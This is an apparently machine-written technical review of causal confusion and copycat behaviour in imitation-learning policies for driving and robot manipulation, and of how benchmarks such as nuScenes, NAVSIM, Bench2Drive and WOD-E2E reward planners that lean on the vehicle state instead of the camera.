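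DAgger is the standard fix for a policy that drifts into situations its training data doesn't cover. The policy drives, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. This requires an expert who can label thousands of situations, and a fixed dataset doesn't provide one.

### More input, worse driving

A telltale sign of this failure is that a policy drives worse after engineers give it more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) centres on this problem and illustrates it with two policies. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on, which is an effect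 of braking rather than a reason for it.

The experiments used two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For each, one policy was trained on the ordinary observation and another on the same observation plus the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small digit in the corner of the screen. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, the best policies scored 15.0 without the digit and −4.0 with it, although the policy with the digit had the lower error on held-out demonstrations.

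De Haan and colleagues added the cue deliberately in these experiments. As evidence that it also arises naturally, they cited results from Wang, Devin and colleagues, who had trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on an overhead view of the road. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved prediction on held-out recordings, lowering perplexity from 0.99 to 0.83. But when driving in the game, the policy with history covered 145 units of distance and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 269 units and 3.4 collisions for the policy without it. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the shorter distance and higher number of human interventions also indicated that the policy with history drove worse.

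These policies did better on held-out recordings, whereas overfitted policies would do worse, so overfitting can't explain this pattern. The held-out recordings come from the same expert, whose previous action predicts the next one as well there as in training.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed finding out by experiment which inputs matter. They describe each observation by separate factors and train a single network on randomly masked versions, so that it can act on any subset of the factors. They then let the network act with different masks, record the total reward for each, and keep the mask that does best. Thirty factors give about a billion masks, too many to test individually, so they fit a linear model that estimates how much each factor contributes to the reward. After 1,000 games of Pong, this method raised the score from −4.0 to 11.6.

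The method does not need labels on individual examples, but it has to interact with the environment, which for a car means driving with policies that may be badly wrong. It also needs the scene described as separate factors. Wen and colleagues wanted to include it in their 2021 comparison but found that it did not scale to driving images.

### A car that stops and does not restart

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues found the problem in a realistic simulation, with a policy that received only one image at a time and the car's current speed. When the recorded car is stationary, it almost always remains stationary in the next frame, so low speed correlates with not accelerating. Policies trained on these recordings stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which they called the inertia problem. These policies used the speed reading as a cue, and later driving planners also came to rely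 on it.

Their benchmark, NoCrash, consists of 25 routes at three levels of traffic, in two towns and six types of weather. The training data cover one of the towns and four of the weather types. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision above a set force. Running a red light doesn't end an episode, but the benchmark records it separately. Because of the time limit, a car that stops and never restarts fails even if it hits nothing.

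The CARLA100 dataset contains 100 hours of driving recorded from a scripted driver with full knowledge of the simulated town. Most of the experiments used 10 of those hours. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for a policy trained with and without the additional task of predicting the car's speed from the image.

| Conditions | Extra speed prediction | Empty town | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
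|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | no | 92 | 72 | 28 |
| Training town and weather | yes | 97 | 83 | 42 |
| New town and weather | no | 66 | 54 | 13 |
| New town and weather | yes | 90 | 56 | 24 |

Predicting speed forces the image features to capture visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space or the state of a traffic light, so the policy depends less on the speed reading. The extra task helped in every row, most of all in an empty new town, but Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars fail to restart.

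Among policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the percentage of episodes that ended with the car standing still, with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds, rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the policy trained on 10 hours had the best overall success rate. The additional hours came from the same scripted driver and contained the same mix of waiting and setting off, so the proportion of decisive frames stayed the same.

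The random seed also had a large effect. Two policies trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds failed in different ways. One crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time because it kept stopping when nothing was in the way. The recordings evidently did not determine which of these behaviors training would produce.

Some errors were unrelated to inertia. The policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the recordings, which looks like an ordinary shortage of examples of the rarer vehicles. Giving more weight to the moments when a light changes would not fix this kind of long tail.

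### Measuring how much a policy copies

In 2020, Wen and colleagues looked for direct evidence that driving policies copy their own previous actions, since a low driving score doesn't prove that they do. They proposed that the copycat problem occurs only when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its input.

Their test trains a small network to predict a policy's next action from only its last nine actions. If the policy responds to the world as the expert does, its actions should be about as hard to predict as the expert's. They applied the test to six simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, and hid the velocities so that a policy needed two successive observations to infer them. The imitators were more predictable than their experts on all six. Prediction error was about a third of the expert's for a running cheetah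 and less than a thirtieth for a humanoid. The most predictable imitators also tended to earn the lowest rewards relative to their experts. One walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some cheetahs never started moving.

History still improved the reward on five of the six bodies. A policy can therefore benefit from past observations while also copying its own past actions, so comparing policies with and without history will miss some cases of copying.

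To stop the copying, Wen and colleagues trained an adversary. One part of the policy, the encoder, compresses the observations into a set of features, e, and another part turns these into an action. The adversary tries to reconstruct the previous action from e. The encoder is trained to minimise

(error in predicting aₜ) − α × (adversary's error in predicting aₜ₋₁ from e and aₜ)

where α sets how strongly it tries to defeat the adversary. The adversary also receives the correct current action, aₜ, and this detail is important. Since the two actions are usually almost the same, removing everything about aₜ₋₁ would remove most of what the policy needs to choose aₜ. Once the adversary knows aₜ, the encoder gains nothing by hiding information that the two actions share.

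The adversary, combined with a penalty on the amount of information in e, raised the reward from 293 to 1,086 on a hopping robot and from 592 to 1,296 on the walker. The experts scored 1,780 and 2,428, respectively. On the hopping robot, the adversary alone improved the reward but made predictions on held-out demonstrations about ten times worse. Wen and colleagues said the gains with image inputs were not yet significant, which matters for driving because the input is mostly images.

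### When repetition has the lower loss

In 2021 Wen and colleagues gave a simple condition for when training favors a policy that repeats its previous action. Let ε be the share of change frames, which are frames whose action a network can't predict from past actions. If the repeating policy has an error of 1 on each change frame and 0 on all others, its average loss is ε.

Now take the policy that drives best among those the network can represent, and call its loss on the recordings L. This is above zero for several reasons: the loss doesn't measure driving quality directly, the recorded actions contain noise, and a network rarely finds an exact fit to a hard task. Training prefers repetition when

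L > ε

If 1 per cent of frames are change frames and the best-driving policy has a loss of 0.03, always repeating the previous action gives a lower loss of 0.01. The brake-light rule beat a careful policy on a natural test set for the same reason, but here the comparison is on the training loss, so it affects which policy training produces.

Giving each change frame a weight w raises the loss of repetition to wε. If the best-driving policy's errors are spread evenly over all frames, its weighted loss is L(1 − ε + wε). It has the lower loss when

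w > [ L / (1 − L) ] × [ (1 − ε) / ε ]

With the same numbers, this is (0.03/0.97) × (0.99/0.01), so a weight above about 3 is enough. Change frames are probably harder for any policy, so assuming evenly spread errors probably underestimates the weight needed. If the best-driving policy had an average error of 0.5 on change frames and the same overall loss, the weight would need to be above 5. If its error on those frames were 1, it would do no better there than repetition, and no weight would help.

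Wen and colleagues call the argument "not fully rigorous or comprehensive". It compares repetition with only one alternative, and another policy might drive well and have a lower loss than repetition. It also assumes enough data to rule out overfitting and that training can easily find the repeating policy.

The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the real share of change frames depends on how large a change in action must be to count. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the action changes between successive frames of CARLA100, where steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1. The squared change was below 0.001 in 68.8 per cent of frames and at least 0.1 in 9.0 per cent. Some of the larger changes are predictable, as when a car straightens after a turn, so they need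 not all count as change frames.

### Weighting each frame by a network that sees only past actions

The condition suggests a remedy, which is to raise the effective share of change frames. Wen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Train a small network to predict the expert's action from the expert's past actions alone.
2. Run it over the recordings and note its squared error in each frame. The error is high where the driver reacts to something outside the car, such as a light turning green.
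3. Turn the errors into weights. In CARLA, the 10 per cent of frames with the highest errors get a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1.
4. Train the driving policy in the usual way on the weighted loss.

The weighted frames then account for about 36 per cent of the total weight. The first three steps use no images and took less than 15 minutes on the largest dataset. If the dataset is small, the network should score only frames it was not trained on, because it could otherwise memorise the changes and give them low errors.

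*Just Train Twice* also relies on the mistakes of a first model, but it has to stop training that model before it learns the relevant feature. Here the first model can never learn that feature, because its input doesn't include the road. However, the engineer has to know the cue beforehand. An engineer who doesn't know it needs another signal, such as the model's uncertainty, which Gupta and colleagues use for offline agents.

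Wen and colleagues tested the method on NoCrash in dense traffic. They trained three policies for each method and ran each policy three times on 100 episodes. Policies that used a history received the current image and the six before it. The table gives the average percentage of successful episodes.

| Policy | With speed input | Without speed input |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| History | 33.0 | 25.7 |
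| History, reweighted by the four steps | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| History, adversary from 2020 | 35.7 | 27.4 |
| History, past frames randomly dropped | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| History, DAgger with 120,000 expert queries | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| History, weighted by a general change detector | 28.7 | 20.0 |
| History, weighted by action frequency | 20.3 | 14.7 |
| History, boosting | 3.0 | 10.0 |

When the policy had a speed reading, adding history lowered success by almost ten points. Reweighting recovered the loss but did not clearly improve on the single-frame policy, whose results varied by almost nine points between runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that a single image mainly lacked the car's own speed, so a policy that already had it could gain little from history. The second column, which shows results without a speed reading, supports this. There, the single-frame policy averaged 35 kilometres an hour and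 had about 85 collisions in 100 episodes. History helped a great deal, and reweighting added another 11 points.

The last three rows show that weighting works only if the right frames get more weight. Weighting by action frequency and boosting both did worse than ordinary training with history in both settings. Weighting by action frequency sorts the recorded actions into six groups, such as turning left or slowing down, and gives rare groups more weight. Each group still consists mostly of frames in which the driver continues what they were doing, so the previous action predicts the next one about as well as before. Tang and colleagues found much the same when they balanced classes but left the link between class and background intact. Boosting gives more weight to frames the policy gets wrong. These include frames where the driver's action changes, but also frames that are hard for other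 reasons, which may be why boosting did so badly.

### Better driving with a higher validation error

Wen and colleagues also reported the error on held-out recordings separately for change frames, here the 10 per cent of frames that were hardest to predict from past actions, and for all other frames. The figures below are in hundredths.

| Speed input | Policy | Change frames | Other frames | All frames |
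|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Single frame | 4.22 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| yes | History | 4.81 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| yes | History, reweighted | 3.73 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| no | Single frame | 11.06 | 4.32 | 4.99 |
| no | History | 7.59 | 1.44 | 2.06 |
| no | History, reweighted | 4.13 | 1.20 | 1.49 |

In the setting with speed, ordinary training with history had the lowest overall error but the worst driving of the three, so choosing between these policies by validation error would have selected the worst driver. Its predictions were better on the nine frames in ten where little changes, but worse on the rest. Reweighting raised the overall error from 1.40 to 1.54 but also raised the success rate from 33.0 to 43.4 per cent.

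The setting without speed fits the inequality less well. There the reweighted policy drove better and had a lower error on both kinds of frame. Both errors were also lower on the training data, where its unweighted loss was 1.67, compared with 2.17 for ordinary training. Ordinary training therefore failed to reach a solution that was better even by the loss it was minimising. Wen and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that rebalancing steered the optimisation away from a shortcut. The two-feature model of the bird photographs offers a mechanism, since training there slows down before the relevant feature has caught up with the cue. Comparing L with ε leaves this out because it covers only which solution has the lower loss, not how long training takes to find it.

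Reweighting reduced the copying but did not end it. Without speed input, a small network that predicted each driver's next action from its past actions had an average error of 0.0160 on the expert, 0.0074 on the ordinary policy and 0.0131 on the reweighted one, where lower error suggests more copying.

If the weights are too flat, the policy behaves much as before, but if they are too steep, it fits ordinary frames badly. Wen and colleagues found that steep weights left some policies unable to stay in their lane. Success in the setting with speed was 41.9, 43.4 and 41.3 per cent for weights of 4, 5 and 6, so the exact value mattered little in that range. However, they chose their settings by reward in the simulator. Because validation error can be misleading, someone with only recordings would have no obvious way to tune the method.

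Noisy labels are another risk. If a recording contains a wrong action, the past actions will predict it badly and the frame will get a high weight. Wen and colleagues did not have this problem, but their CARLA expert was a program, which doesn't make the stray movements that human drivers do.

### Predicting the change in the action

Chuang and colleagues changed the network instead of the weights. Their policy has two streams. The first takes the history and learns to predict only the change in the action, r = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The second takes the current image and a feature, m, from the middle of the first stream, and outputs the action. They stop the second stream's gradient at m so that training this stream cannot reshape m to carry the previous action.

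The reason for predicting the change comes from information theory. Ideally m would contain as much as possible about the current action that the previous action doesn't already reveal. This quantity is the conditional mutual information I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). If aₜ₋₁ is known, then aₜ and r determine each other, so it equals

H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m, aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m)

where H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. The inequality holds because extra knowledge can't increase uncertainty. The data fix the first term on the right, so training can only raise this lower bound by reducing H(r | m), which means getting better at predicting the change.

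On NoCrash in dense traffic, without speed input, the single-frame policy completed 13.1 of 100 episodes in the training town. The policy with history completed 34.1, the policy with history and the weighting of Wen and colleagues completed 41.9, and the two-stream policy completed 52.0. In a new town, the last three completed 15.3, 16.3 and 25.7. Ordinary training with history scored 34.1 in the training town here but 25.7 in the earlier paper under nominally similar conditions, so the gains within each paper are more informative than comparisons between the papers.

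Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying. They took frames in which the car was moving and the policy's action was to continue, then replaced the whole history with copies of the current image, which made the car appear to be standing still. A policy that responded to the road ahead should still have driven on, because the current image was unchanged. The ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.9 per cent of cases, the reweighted one in 23.0 per cent and the two-stream one in 16.2 per cent. This test gives stronger evidence of copying than a driving score does, because it changes only the apparent motion.

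A control experiment in the same paper complicates this explanation. When the first stream was trained to predict the previous action, which is the cue itself, the policy still succeeded in 47.0 episodes, with a spread of 5.1 between runs. This is below 52.0 but far above the 34.1 from ordinary training. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping the two streams separate, and less from what the first stream predicts.

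### Robot policies with long histories

Recent work has studied the same question in robot manipulation, where some tasks require memory. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of an object whose weight is off-centre. A robot can sense this while lifting the object, but a policy that receives only the last few moments of input no longer has that information when it needs to grasp the object again.

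*BPP* (2026) argues that a long history causes problems besides the copying of past actions. A longer sequence of images also contains more irrelevant patterns that happen to match the expert's actions, and the demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible histories. *BPP* therefore uses a model trained on images and text to pick out a few meaningful moments, such as the completion of a step, and shows the policy only those. This shortens the input, whereas the 2021 method gives key frames more weight in the loss.

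*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite fault in diffusion policies, whose successive actions are too weakly linked. A diffusion policy generates a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by the robot's observations. Torne and colleagues measured how well a small network could predict each action from the one before, as Wen and colleagues had done in 2020 with nine past actions. On three simulated tasks, policies trained by ordinary regression were more predictable than the human demonstrators, the familiar copycat pattern. Diffusion policies were less predictable than the demonstrators, with a link between successive actions 10 to 100 times weaker.

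They concluded that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions, and their remedy is almost the opposite of the adversary. They train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which encourages it to retain the information that the adversary would remove. When it acts, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches the robot's actual actions. Across six simulated tasks, this improved success by more than 60 per cent on average over diffusion policies with the same history but without this training.

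The predictability measure isn't conclusive on its own, because random variation in the sampled actions would also make a diffusion policy harder to predict, even if it used its history well. The improvement on tasks that require memory is better evidence, though its cause is disputed. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method and found that part of the benefit came from freezing the image-processing layers, which Torne and colleagues had done to save memory and computation.

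Agarwal and colleagues also question how fragile long histories are. They trained almost 200 diffusion policies on five simulated tasks with histories of up to 80 steps, and varied the network design and the amount of data. One common design often failed badly with long histories, similar to what Torne and colleagues found. Another design, which lets the action generator attend to individual past observations, did well on many tasks with a normal amount of data. On tasks that a policy could solve with a short history, the disadvantage of a long history shrank as the amount of data grew.

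In one task used by Agarwal and colleagues, a robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, moves away, and then pushes it back to where it started. With half the normal data, policies with long histories often failed to push the block properly. When they succeeded, they usually returned it to the correct side, so memory was not the main problem. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the policies had overfitted to too few demonstrations. With limited data, training one policy on a mixture of short and long histories improved success by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task.

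The block-pushing results differ from the driving results, where extra recordings made the inertia problem worse and held-out predictions showed no sign of overfitting. More demonstrations helped the block-pushing policies learn a skill they lacked, while more hours of CARLA driving repeated the same rare changes at the same low frequency. The experiments also used different kinds of policy, and Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

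## Driving planners that score well without their cameras

The policies in the CARLA experiments output steering and pedal commands. Many newer driving systems instead output a plan, a list of the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds. These planners receive camera images, a driving command (turn left, go straight or turn right) and often the vehicle state, such as speed, acceleration and yaw angle (the direction in which the car points). The vehicle state is a strong cue because a moving car usually keeps moving in much the same way. For the same reason, a policy can score well by repeating its previous action.

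In 2023 researchers usually tested such planners on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. In this open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for the next three seconds at each frame. It is scored on how far this path lies, in metres, from the one the human driver took, and on how often the path overlaps another road user. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that 73.9 per cent of the data is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough.

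### A planner with 21 numbers as input

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained AD-MLP, a small planning network that uses no camera images. Its 21 inputs are the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and the driving command. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a planner that uses camera images to map the road and the vehicles on it. With only the past positions and headings, AD-MLP had an error of 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration lowered the error to 0.49, then adding velocity lowered it to 0.35, and adding the command lowered it to 0.29.

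Li and colleagues objected that the past positions come from the human driver and might leak part of the answer. Their version, Ego-MLP, uses only velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and the command. They compared it with VAD and with UniAD, another camera-based planner.

| Planner | Cameras | Vehicle state | Error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
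| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

VAD and UniAD matched or came close to Ego-MLP's error only when they also received the vehicle state. The cameras seemed to add nothing by the two standard measures.

Li and colleagues introduced the measure in the last column because a path can stay close to the driver's and still run over a kerb. On that measure the cameras did help, and UniAD crossed the road edge about half as often as Ego-MLP. They also found that engineers could improve the collision rate while making the planner less safe. UniAD has an optional final step that moves the planned path away from other road users. In one version of the planner, this step lowered collisions from 0.62 to 0.51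 per cent but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent.

In the set-up of Zhai and colleagues, the driving command also contains information about the path that the planner has to predict. A frame gets the command "turn left" if the recorded car moves more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. A planner without cameras gets this help too.

### Blank images and a false speed

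Two planners can reach the same error in different ways, so equal scores don't prove that VAD ignores its cameras. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by changing its inputs after training.

| Change to the input | Error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
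| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects or lanes, yet its plans were on average only nine centimetres further from the driver's. The vehicle state and the command were therefore enough for a good score on most frames. The images still had some influence, since collisions rose by about 60 per cent and road-edge crossings by half without them, but this barely shows in the average error because easy frames dominate it.

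The false speeds had a much larger effect. The images were unchanged and VAD detected objects as well as before, so evidence of the car's true speed was still available. But VAD's plans followed the false speed almost in proportion. Raising or lowering the speed by half added about three metres of error, and setting it to zero added about six.

A planner should be sensitive to speed, because speed largely determines where a car can be in three seconds. The more worrying result is that the images did so little to correct a speed reading they contradicted. Neither intervention reproduces the most important case on a real road, where the speed reading is accurate but something ahead requires the car to change its speed or path.

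The last row also shows that a planner can do well on the road-edge measure by barely moving. When VAD's speed input was zero, it planned to stay almost still, so its crossings fell to 1.23 per cent.

### One version is safer on average and the other on turns

Li and colleagues also built BEV-Planner, a simple planner that predicts a path from a bird's-eye view computed from the camera images. They trained one version only to plan and another to map the road as well, and gave neither the vehicle state. Learning to map made the planner worse on straight driving and better on turns. The first two columns below give their collision rates, and the other two are calculated from the weighted sum that defines a test average.

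| Version | Straight | Turns | Average with 13% turns | Average with 50% turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without map | 0.40% | 2.25% | 0.64% | 1.33% |
| With map | 0.91% | 0.78% | 0.89% | 0.85% |

Turns make up 13 per cent of the evaluation set, so the average favours the version without a map. Equal weights reverse the order. If s is the share of turns, the two versions tie when

0.40(1 − s) + 2.25s = 0.91(1 − s) + 0.78s

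which gives s = 0.51/1.98, or about 26 per cent. Below that share the map looks harmful, and above it the map looks useful. (The 13 per cent counts turns in the evaluation set, while the 73.9 per cent counts straight driving in the dataset, so the two need not add up to 100.)

The better choice therefore depends on where the car will drive. The version without a map would have fewer collisions on motorways, and the version with a map would probably have fewer on city-centre deliveries.

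The evidence for this reversal is fairly thin. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation*, count 710 turning frames among the 6,019 in the evaluation set. At the three-second mark, the two versions collided on 4.84 and 2.05 per cent of turns, which would be about 34 and 15 frames. The published overall rate for the version without a map is 0.59 per cent, not the 0.64 computed above, so the figures don't match exactly. The map increased the distance from the driver's path on straight driving and, slightly, on turns, so that measure shows no reversal. Li and colleagues suggest that lane information interferes with planning on straight roads, but they did not isolate the cause.

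### The case for keeping open-loop tests

Guo and colleagues argue for keeping open-loop tests, even if a network without cameras can match the best planners on them. They blame the metrics and the mix of test cases instead. Straight driving dominates nuScenes, so simple extrapolation scores well, but planners still differ when turns are scored separately. Open-loop tests are also quick to run, which helps when comparing many designs.

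Their own results provide a good example. They compared UniAD with their planner, UAD, in a version that lacked special training for turns. This version had the lower error overall, 0.97 metres to UniAD's 1.03, because it did better on straight driving (0.89 to 0.98). On left turns it was worse, at 1.55 metres to 1.48, and on right turns clearly worse, at 1.51 to 1.27. The average had again hidden which planner handled turns better, and splitting the same open-loop results revealed it. The tie here comes at about 35 per cent turns. (Guo and colleagues measure error at one, two and three seconds, while Li and colleagues average all the errors up to each of those times, so the figures from the two papers are not comparable.)

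To improve turning, Guo and colleagues rotated the bird's-eye view and the recorded path together by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and trained the planner to give consistent answers. The error fell from 1.51 to 1.16 metres on right turns and from 1.55 to 1.39 metres on left turns. A straight path stays straight when rotated, so this adds no turns to the data. It probably helps because the planner can no longer do well by defaulting to a path straight ahead.

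Splitting by command also has limits. Turning frames contain more decisive examples than straight ones, meaning frames where the current motion predicts the wrong plan, but the command doesn't identify these examples reliably. A frame in which the car has to brake for a pedestrian is decisive but counts as "straight", while a frame in the middle of a long bend counts as a turn even though the car is already turning and the vehicle state gives the right plan.

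### Keeping the scene and the vehicle state apart

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this shortcut more to the network's design than to the data. Planners such as VAD add the vehicle state while the network is still building its representation of the scene, so later layers can rely on the state and bypass the images. The paper's planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One builds its scene representation without the vehicle state, the other uses the state freely, and a final module combines their proposals.

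On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had an average error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12 per cent, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28 per cent for the version of VAD that Tang and colleagues retrained. Both planners did well on straight driving, and Tang and colleagues report a clear advantage for AdaptiveAD on turns. VAD's error on turns was 0.91 metres and AdaptiveAD's was 0.63 metres, but AdaptiveAD's figure comes from Turning-nuScenes, a separately defined collection of turning scenes, so the two are not directly comparable. VAD's collision rate on turns, 0.18 per cent, was below its overall rate. At rates this low, a few frames can decide which planner ranks higher. Zhai and colleagues calculated that a gap of 0.05 percentage points on nuScenes amounts to two or three cases.

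Tang and colleagues then repeated the false-speed test, including on two newer benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

| Planner and speed input | nuScenes error | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, true speed | 0.61 m | 81.2 | 16.9% |
| VAD, speed zero | 5.54 m | 51.5 | 3.5% |
| AdaptiveAD, true speed | 0.47 m | 86.4 | 19.2% |
| AdaptiveAD, speed zero | 4.08 m | 61.4 | 5.8% |

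AdaptiveAD did better in every row, and Tang and colleagues conclude that it relies much less on the vehicle state. The relative changes on nuScenes suggest a smaller improvement, since setting the speed to zero multiplied VAD's error by about 9.1 and AdaptiveAD's by 8.7. AdaptiveAD still had a branch that depended on the speed reading, and the module that combined the branches evidently did not learn to discount it.

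### Three newer tests with a different mix

Benchmarks since nuScenes have reduced the share of easy driving in different ways.

| Test | How it changes the mix | Do the planner's actions affect what it sees next? |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | Removes frames that a constant speed would solve | No |
| Bench2Drive | Gives 44 scenario types five routes each | Yes |
| WOD-E2E | Selects rare situations from millions of miles | No |

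NAVSIM tests planners on recorded drives, with near-trivial frames filtered out. The planner receives one frame and outputs a fixed four-second path, which the test simulates while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is the product of three terms: one for avoiding at-fault collisions, one for staying on the drivable area, and a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision. A serious failure on either of the first two therefore results in a very low score, even if the weighted average is high.

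The filter had a large effect. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists a score of 20.7 for holding a constant velocity and 66.4 for a small network given only the vehicle state and command. The recorded human driver scores 94.8. The same kind of network had matched the best planners on nuScenes, but with the filter it scored nearly 30 points below them.

Current planners score almost as high as the human driver. *WTR-Drive* (2026) reports 94.66 on NAVSIM's first version and 88.24 on the second, which adds terms such as lane keeping and traffic-light compliance. Scores on the second version need careful interpretation because, according to *CausalDrive* (2026), the original evaluation code did not apply a filter based on human behaviour, and the *WTR-Drive* score was also calculated without such a correction. Under the original code, a network given only the vehicle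 state scores 64.0 on the second version.

### Memories in place of the camera

Löwens and colleagues tested whether a planner must understand the traffic around it to score close to a human on NAVSIM. They took DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, and replaced its view of the current scene with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. The planner received up to ten of these memories, all recorded within 20 metres of its current position. They could show it the lanes, the crossings and how busy the place tends to be, but not which vehicles were currently there or whether the light was red.

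| Input to the planner | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Vehicle state and command, small network | 66.4 |
| Vehicle state and command, DrivoR | 72.9 |
| The same, plus memories of the place | 91.1 |
| The same, plus current camera images | 93.7 |

Removing the camera cost DrivoR 20.8 points, and the memories restored 18.2 of them. The collision term fell only from 99.0 to 98.3.

The vehicle state explains part of this. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes where the planner correctly stopped at a crossing or red light it could not see. In most of them, the car was already braking when the four seconds began, so the planner only had to keep braking and use its memory of the crossing to determine where to stop. The planner with memories also drove more cautiously than DrivoR, particularly where dense traffic was likely, and a slower car meets fewer hazards in four seconds.

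The filter removes frams that a constant-velocity prediction would solve, but it keeps frames in which the driver has already begun to brake. These are still aligned examples, because the current motion indicates the right action. A better filter would compare each frame with the prediction of a network given the whole vehicle state, much as Wen and colleagues scored frames by how badly past actions predicted the next action.

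The experiment measures what a planner needs to score well on NAVSIM. A planner can still look at the traffic even if doing so doesn't raise its score. Scoring well without cameras is also different from memorising locations during training. Löwens and colleagues tested camera-based planners on locations kept out of the training data and found no sign that the planners depended on having seen a location before.

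### Equal coverage in a simulator

Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, is a nearly balanced test set. Its 220 short routes cover 44 interactive scenarios, with five routes for each. According to *GGDriver* (2026), its results include a separate success rate for each driving ability.

Planners without cameras do badly on Bench2Drive. Löwens and colleagues report that replacing the camera with memories caused much larger drops there than on NAVSIM, and they cite the benchmark's creators' finding that AD-MLP fails. The creators attribute that failure to a mix of driving with less straight driving. But the planner also drives in closed loop over longer routes, and its initial state does not indicate the coming manoeuvre. Without a test that changes one of these factors at a time, it is hard to say how much of the drop is due to the mix.

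### Situations from 0.03 per cent of driving

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) criticise NAVSIM because it can only select from what its source recordings contain, and they built Waymo's test from a much larger pool of driving. In one sample of 6.39 million miles, automatic rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept 30 per cent of that, leaving about 0.03 per cent of the original driving. The dataset has 4,021 segments in eleven categories, including construction zones, cyclists, debris on the road and vehicles that cut in.

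Rare situations also need a different score. If a scooter falls in front of the car, swerving partly off the road may be right, and the recorded driver's response is only one of several good ones. Xu and colleagues had trained raters score three possible paths per situation from 0 to 10. The planner's path earns

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where s is the rating of a reference path and d is the planner's distance from it divided by the permitted tolerance. (The distance along the road and the distance to the side have separate tolerances, and the worse result counts.) At higher speeds the sideways tolerance is one metre at the three-second mark. A planner 0.8 metres to the side of a path rated 10 gets the full 10, and one 1.2 metres away gets about 6.3. The test takes the best result among the three reference paths, averages over three and five seconds, and never gives less than 4.

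*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) states that the overall score is the mean over the eleven categories, so each category counts equally however many segments it has. That paper also reports the highest published result, 8.135. The top score has risen slowly. The previous best was 8.079, from *DriveMA* (2026), and *FROST-Drive* (2026) listed 8.043 at the top of the leaderboard in January. A smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on the hardest category, which Waymo's staff selected by hand.

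Distance from the recorded driver is a poor predictor of the raters' score here. In the January ranking, *FROST-Drive* was third by the raters' score with an average distance of 3.57 metres over five seconds, while the planner just behind it stayed closer to the recorded driver, at 2.89 metres.

Like results on a balanced test set, these scores don't estimate how well a planner drives from day to day.

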